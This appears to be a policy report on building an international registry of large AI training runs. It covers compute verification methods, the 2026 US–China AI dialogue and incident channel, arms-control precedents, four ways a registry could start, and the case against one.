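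Some researchers would focus on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because few factories make the chips and developers may be able to spread a run over many sites. They expect most of their methods to need years of research, but argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so inspectors could start by counting chips and installing cameras. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes similar inspections, in which inspectors would also examine activity logs and records of large training runs.

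The Oxford report deliberately makes the problem harder. Harack and colleagues assume that:

- developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency;
- better algorithms may rapidly reduce the compute needed for a given capability;
- armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work;
- treaties may have to cover even that work in detail.

They conclude that, under these assumptions, states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. One of their plans uses devices that record fingerprints of the data moving through each data centre. The states would also jointly build and guard a neutral data centre, where software could test the original data without showing it to either side. The plan should be easier to carry out if some of these harsh assumptions prove wrong. But it would require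 governments to let foreign experts inspect and monitor their hardware.

Baker and colleagues take on the easier task of checking work that uses thousands of chips for several months. They describe six largely independent layers of checks. Three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence. The others use security features in chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. States could use some of the main methods in these studies much sooner than others.

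| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness | Assessed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Missing or extra chips at known sites | Under a year, with access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Satellite images | New data centres and power supplies | Under a year, but unlikely to distinguish AI from other computing | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programmes | False or missing entries | Ready to introduce; effectiveness unclear | Baker and colleagues |
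| Interviews and intelligence | False or missing entries | Well-established methods; effectiveness unclear | Baker and colleagues |
| Re-running parts of declared jobs | False entries | Unsolved technical problems | Baker and colleagues |
| Power meters and other sensors | Undeclared work on known clusters | Unsolved technical problems | Baker and colleagues |
| Devices outside the chip, such as network recorders | False entries and undeclared work on known clusters | Perhaps several months of focused work, but open questions about large-scale use | Harack and colleagues |
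| Chips that report their location | Chips that have left their declared site | Two to four years | Scher and Thiergart |
| New security features inside chips | False entries and undeclared work | Several years | Harack and colleagues |

The estimate for network recorders looks optimistic. Baker and colleagues warn that the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips. The studies share some authors, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be. Scher contributed to the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage worked on both the Oxford and RAND reports.

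The newest study is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), which the Safe AI Forum published in November. Shih, Song and their colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, examine how the United States and China could turn broad goals into specific claims that each can check. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Inspections and interviews seem to belong under oversight, cryptographic checks under proof, and monitoring devices under infrastructure. The researchers say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies.

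Some of that testing has begun. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that in 2026 it was building a pilot system to record network traffic and recompute jobs on one rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing was letting a government-funded team attack its equipment on H100 servers and publish the results, including failures. Amodo develops these tools, which is a reason for some caution about its confidence that verification is possible. A test on one rack also provides little evidence of how the system would perform on 100,000 chips whose owner wanted to defeat it.

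### Whether training is too easy to hide

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* raised a more basic objection: "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". The company added that training uses general-purpose inputs, and that a developer who secretly continued while others paused could take the lead. It did not rule out verification in principle, but noted that earlier arms-control systems had taken decades to build. Anthropic still supports having the option of a verified slowdown.

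Goldstein (2026) takes up the objection in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Goldstein argues that nobody could enforce a pause without controlling the chip supply chain, and considers China unlikely to cooperate. Goldstein also reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by more than 300 per cent a year since 2022. Such growth makes reconciliation harder. If the country with a million H100s had four million a year later, officials would have to account for over 99 per cent of chip-hours, instead of 97 per cent, to rule out the same run of 10^26 FLOP.

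The usual reply, that the equipment is much easier to see than the run, is convincing for the largest runs but weak for the small ones that the stricter draft treaties would prohibit. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security, calls computing resources moderately transparent, because data centres and their power sources are visible and an agreement could require operators to hand over usage logs. At 700 watts each, Merrow's 30,000 H100s would draw 21 megawatts before cooling. But 1,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, would draw only 0.7 megawatts and be much harder to pick out.

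An observer also can't tell what a data centre's chips are doing just by seeing it. Intelligence agencies may be able to find out, but Harack and colleagues do not expect them to do so reliably or equally well on both sides. They conclude that outside observation cannot verify compliance with rules on AI development unless the inspected state cooperates.

Whistleblowers could help expose undeclared runs because a large run involves many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They suggest letting employees meet inspectors regularly and see some of their employer's declarations in confidence, so that an engineer could notice if a run they had worked on was missing. However, a state could limit a secret project to a small, closely watched group, and automation may reduce the number of people it needs. Anthropic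 says its own model wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added in May 2026. People would still have to build and maintain the data centres, so inspectors should talk to those workers as well as AI researchers.

A government that learns of a hidden run through a spy or a cyber operation may keep quiet to protect its source. Registry rules could make such information easier to act on by letting any member ask about a site without explaining why. The state that received the question would then have to account for the site's chip-hours.

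## Which states would join, and what could come first

A registry of training runs would be most useful if both the United States and China took part, because their companies build the most capable models. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to keep talking about AI, but they did not agree to tell each other about training runs.

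### The US–China dialogue

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed an official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced on 20 September that the dialogue now existed, after talks in New York with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. The United States had also proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026).

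Both governments confirmed the plan a few days later, after Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical. But the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, where the Chinese text has "AI". A treaty would need to define such terms, since the draft treaties use "superintelligence" for something far more powerful than today's models.

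The first round took place under the two countries' economic consultation mechanism, according to China Daily's *Consensus reached on key issues* (2026). This gives AI a place in regular meetings between senior officials. The same meetings cover tariffs and farm exports, so either side could withhold cooperation on AI to gain something on trade, or the reverse. Trade and finance officials would need technical help to judge a FLOP estimate.

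On 10 November, Bessent said that in the next round the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Bessent, the main result on AI was an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not start major military action on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the new understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

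BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports a wider agreement on safety. However, BigGo is a news aggregator, and the phrase "minimum guardrails" does not appear in Bessent's account. By early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate session of the dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or the opening of the incident channel. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

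### From incident alerts to notice of training runs

Governments would use an incident alert to report that something has gone wrong, whereas they would give notice of a large training run before it starts, even if nothing ever goes wrong. Merrow's run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP could last its full 87 days without causing an incident, so the other government would not hear about it through the incident channel. A much smaller model might cause a serious incident after release, even though its training never came near a reporting threshold.

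The channel is also barely defined. Public statements don't reveal who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University whom Lim and Kok interviewed, wants named points of contact, a way to classify incidents and procedures for emergencies. To carry notices of training runs as well, the channel would need five more things:

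1. **A trigger.** The governments could choose a compute threshold, or have each large developer report its five largest runs of the year.
2. **A deadline.** Five days before the start would probably suit developers.
3. **A short form.** It could ask for the developer, expected FLOP, start and end dates, and host country.
4. **A source of information.** Merrow would have to volunteer the facts until Congress passed a law requiring them.
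5. **A limit on use.** Neither side should use a notice to choose targets for sanctions or export controls.

The registration form should probably not ask which other models a developer used for training. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by collecting their output, a practice called distillation, and China called the accusation groundless. A Chinese company that truthfully named an American model could be supplying evidence against itself.

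During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other both kinds of notice. Under a 1971 agreement, each had to tell the other immediately about any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and give advance notice of missile tests that would extend beyond its territory toward the other. A 1988 agreement required at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range ballistic missile launch, including the date, launch area and impact area. American presidents concluded both agreements without a Senate vote.

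Missile-test notices are a useful precedent for the form of a registry entry, because three facts were enough. But radar and satellites could detect a launch, so a government that gave no notice risked other countries mistaking its test for an attack. Other governments won't mistake Merrow's training run for an attack and may not notice it at all, so a government has less incentive to report it.

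Routine notices could still make the incident channel more reliable. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". Officials who exchange a short form every month would know whom to call and would find out early if the other side had stopped answering.

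### What the governments want

The US administration prefers voluntary arrangements. Its testing framework is formally voluntary, and the White House accord leaves reports with company boards. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down because he thinks this would help China catch up. In Shenzhen he told other leaders that the United States would oppose regulation, but news agencies differ over a crucial word. In Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), he opposes "any form of robust regulation", while Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı*, has "globalist" regulation.

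Trump might accept a light international register if he objects to robust regulation, but only a domestic one if he objects to globalist regulation. Either objection makes a binding treaty unlikely while he is in office. The administration seems more open to dealing with China directly. In September, Bessent argued for "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. He was talking about incidents, but the same argument would apply to training runs.

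China speaks more favourably of international rules than the United States does. In October its foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed that the two countries "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Xi called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China has also promoted a global AI cooperation organisation since 2025. None of this commits China to disclosing what its companies train, and Lim and Kok say that Beijing objects to measures that could stop it from catching up.

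China now has another reason for caution. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies can rent in foreign data centres. If China now declared a training run in south-east Asia, it would show the United States where these restrictions were not working.

The European Union already receives advance notice of some large runs, so it would have to change less than other participants. It could share its definitions, its experience with filings and, under confidentiality agreements, notices of models meant for its market.

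States without frontier developers have different interests. Indonesia and Malaysia host data centres and could use accurate declarations to reassure the Americans who control the supply of chips, but they might lose Chinese customers as a result. A country with neither developers nor large clusters would have nothing to declare, but it might join to learn about models its citizens will use, or to influence the rules before the leading powers fix them.

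Such countries have a seat in the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created the dialogue in August 2025, restricted it to non-military AI and scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. Its topics include safe and trustworthy systems, the gap in AI capacity between countries, human rights, open-source models and the compatibility of national rules, but not the registration of training runs. The General Assembly also asked the co-chairs for a summary instead of a negotiated agreement, so even a popular proposal for a registry would not have bound anyone. The United States is unlikely to let the dialogue become more than this. In September 2025 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN that his government rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

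### Calls to slow AI development

Pressure for government action in 2026 came mostly from people who wanted to be able to slow AI development. In July, over 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement calling on the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. They mainly asked for a slowdown, not a registry, but governments could hardly organise a slowdown without knowing who was training what.

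In his essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei called for cooperation between companies and a competition-law waiver, neither of which would create a duty to register runs. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous. Someone who holds both views needs evidence about Chinese training before supporting a long slowdown, and declarations to a registry could supply a little of it.

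In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced steps that Anthropic was taking by itself. The company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. Anthropic disclosed these steps voluntarily, and they are not a proposal for registration. Outsiders have no record of when Anthropic originally planned to start pre-training, so they can't confirm that it waited. If a registry held the planned start date and later the actual one, an official could compare them to check the delay.

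Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Registration would at most help enforce the ban and the pause. The bill had not become law by December, and in November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. To enforce that ban, officials would need to know how a company uses its models internally, which a list of training runs would not show.

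### Four places to start

Governments or companies could begin an international registry in at least four ways.

| Starting point | Members needed | First possible entry | Incentive to join | Likeliest way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral exchange | United States and China | One completed run from each country | Each learns about its main rival | A political dispute suspends it |
| Club of states with existing duties | EU and South Korea, then countries that host data centres | An EU notice shared with South Korea | More information for little new law | Most large runs take place outside the club |
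| Voluntary company register | The leading American developers and at least one Chinese one | Compute and dates for a released model | Public trust; proof that a company kept a promise | Companies stop filing when it becomes inconvenient |
| UN instrument | A majority of the General Assembly; in practice also the United States and China | One state's voluntary list of large runs | A voice for states without developers | Wide membership but few useful entries |

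A bilateral exchange between the United States and China could start with completed training runs. Each government might list one well-known model, with the month its training ended and a broad range for its compute. This would reveal almost nothing, but it would require the two sides to agree on a form and on how to count FLOP. After a few exchanges, they could move to advance notice of new runs. China could order a company to provide the information, while the United States would at first have to request it.

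This is the only option that deals directly with the two leading powers, but it is the most exposed to politics. In August 2022, China cancelled several military talks with the United States and suspended talks on climate change after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Either government could easily suspend an exchange of training notices for similar reasons. The two governments could agree in advance to keep the technical office open during a dispute, but that promise would be hard to enforce.

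A **club of states with existing duties** could begin without the United States or China. South Korea doesn't require notice before training, so the European Commission would at first provide more information than it received. South Korea could provide more in return by amending its rules or by reporting on large clusters in its territory. Japan and Singapore might be useful later members, since Chinese and American companies rent computing power in Asia.

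Many of the club's entries would describe American models, and Trump has threatened tariffs over European rules that he thinks discriminate against American technology companies. Members could lower the risk of tariffs by using the same form for every developer and by offering the United States access to entries about its own companies. Even then, the club would learn nothing about a training run in Texas if Merrow never sold the resulting model to club members.

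The fastest option is a **voluntary register** set up by companies, because no government would have to agree to it. Anthropic has published figures for three unreleased models, which shows that at least one leading developer will disclose more than the law requires. The first entries could cover released models, and a neutral office could keep planned start dates confidential from rivals. However, the companies that most need watching have the least reason to join. Several large developers have not taken part in the OECD's voluntary reporting, which asks for much less sensitive information.

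The United Nations has started a register with voluntary entries before. Its register of space objects began with a General Assembly resolution in 1961, and a treaty that made registration compulsory for the states that joined it took effect 15 years later. The UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which states have voluntarily reported imports and exports of major weapons since the early 1990s, is a less encouraging example. China stopped reporting later in that decade because the United States had listed its arms sales to Taiwan, and resumed only in 2007. An AI register would face the same dispute, since Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and has its own data centres but is not a UN member.

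The four options are compatible, and the first to start will probably influence the others. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Sedensky that other countries may follow the precedent of the US–China notification mechanism. Whoever starts first should therefore use a form that the others could adopt, with a common rule for counting FLOP and an identifying number for each run. Otherwise nobody could combine the separate sets of entries in a later registry.

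### The case against starting at all

One argument against starting a registry is that it would expose training runs to rivals. This could lead to sabotage or leaked secrets, and notice of a run might also speed up the AI race. If American officials learned that a Chinese company was about to start the largest run in the world, their first reaction could be to demand a bigger one. This worry is realistic because the Trump administration already treats the American lead as its best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

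Governments can limit what they disclose, but an entry that gives only a country, a year and a compute range of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP would be nearly impossible to check. States that start with such entries should treat them as practice, not as evidence of compliance.

The fear that a registry would entrench large companies also applies to leading states. Leading developers would probably help write the reporting form, and a threshold that at first only triggers reporting could later become a limit on training for everyone who has not yet crossed it. States without frontier developers may see a parallel with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which separates five nuclear powers from everyone else. A registry would avoid that division at the start if it applied the same duties to every member and had no power to refuse a run. But its founders could not guarantee that later governments would keep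 those terms, so a state with AI ambitions has some reason to stay out or to insist on a veto over new duties.

False reassurance is the hardest of these problems to solve. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged annual declarations about their laboratories since 1987. The Soviet Union took part while it ran a huge secret weapons programme, which Russia admitted only in 1992. The declarations gave other members very little chance of discovering it. An AI registry without inspections could be just as misleading, and politicians might cite it as a reason not to negotiate anything stronger.

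Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore quoted by Lim and Kok, raises a similar doubt about the incident channel. He considers it an achievable way to build confidence but questions whether the two governments will use it effectively. He expects little change in their competition and notes that companies have no part in the arrangement. A registry would at least involve companies, because they hold the information it needs, but it would not remove their reasons to race.

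One remedy would be to publish an estimate of what the registry leaves out. Suppose a country has a million H100s, which could supply 2.16 billion chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. Merrow's first run used 72 million. If that were the country's only declared run, and all of it fell within the quarter, the registry would account for about 3 per cent of the available computing time. Officials who saw that figure next to the entry would be much less likely to assume the registry was complete.
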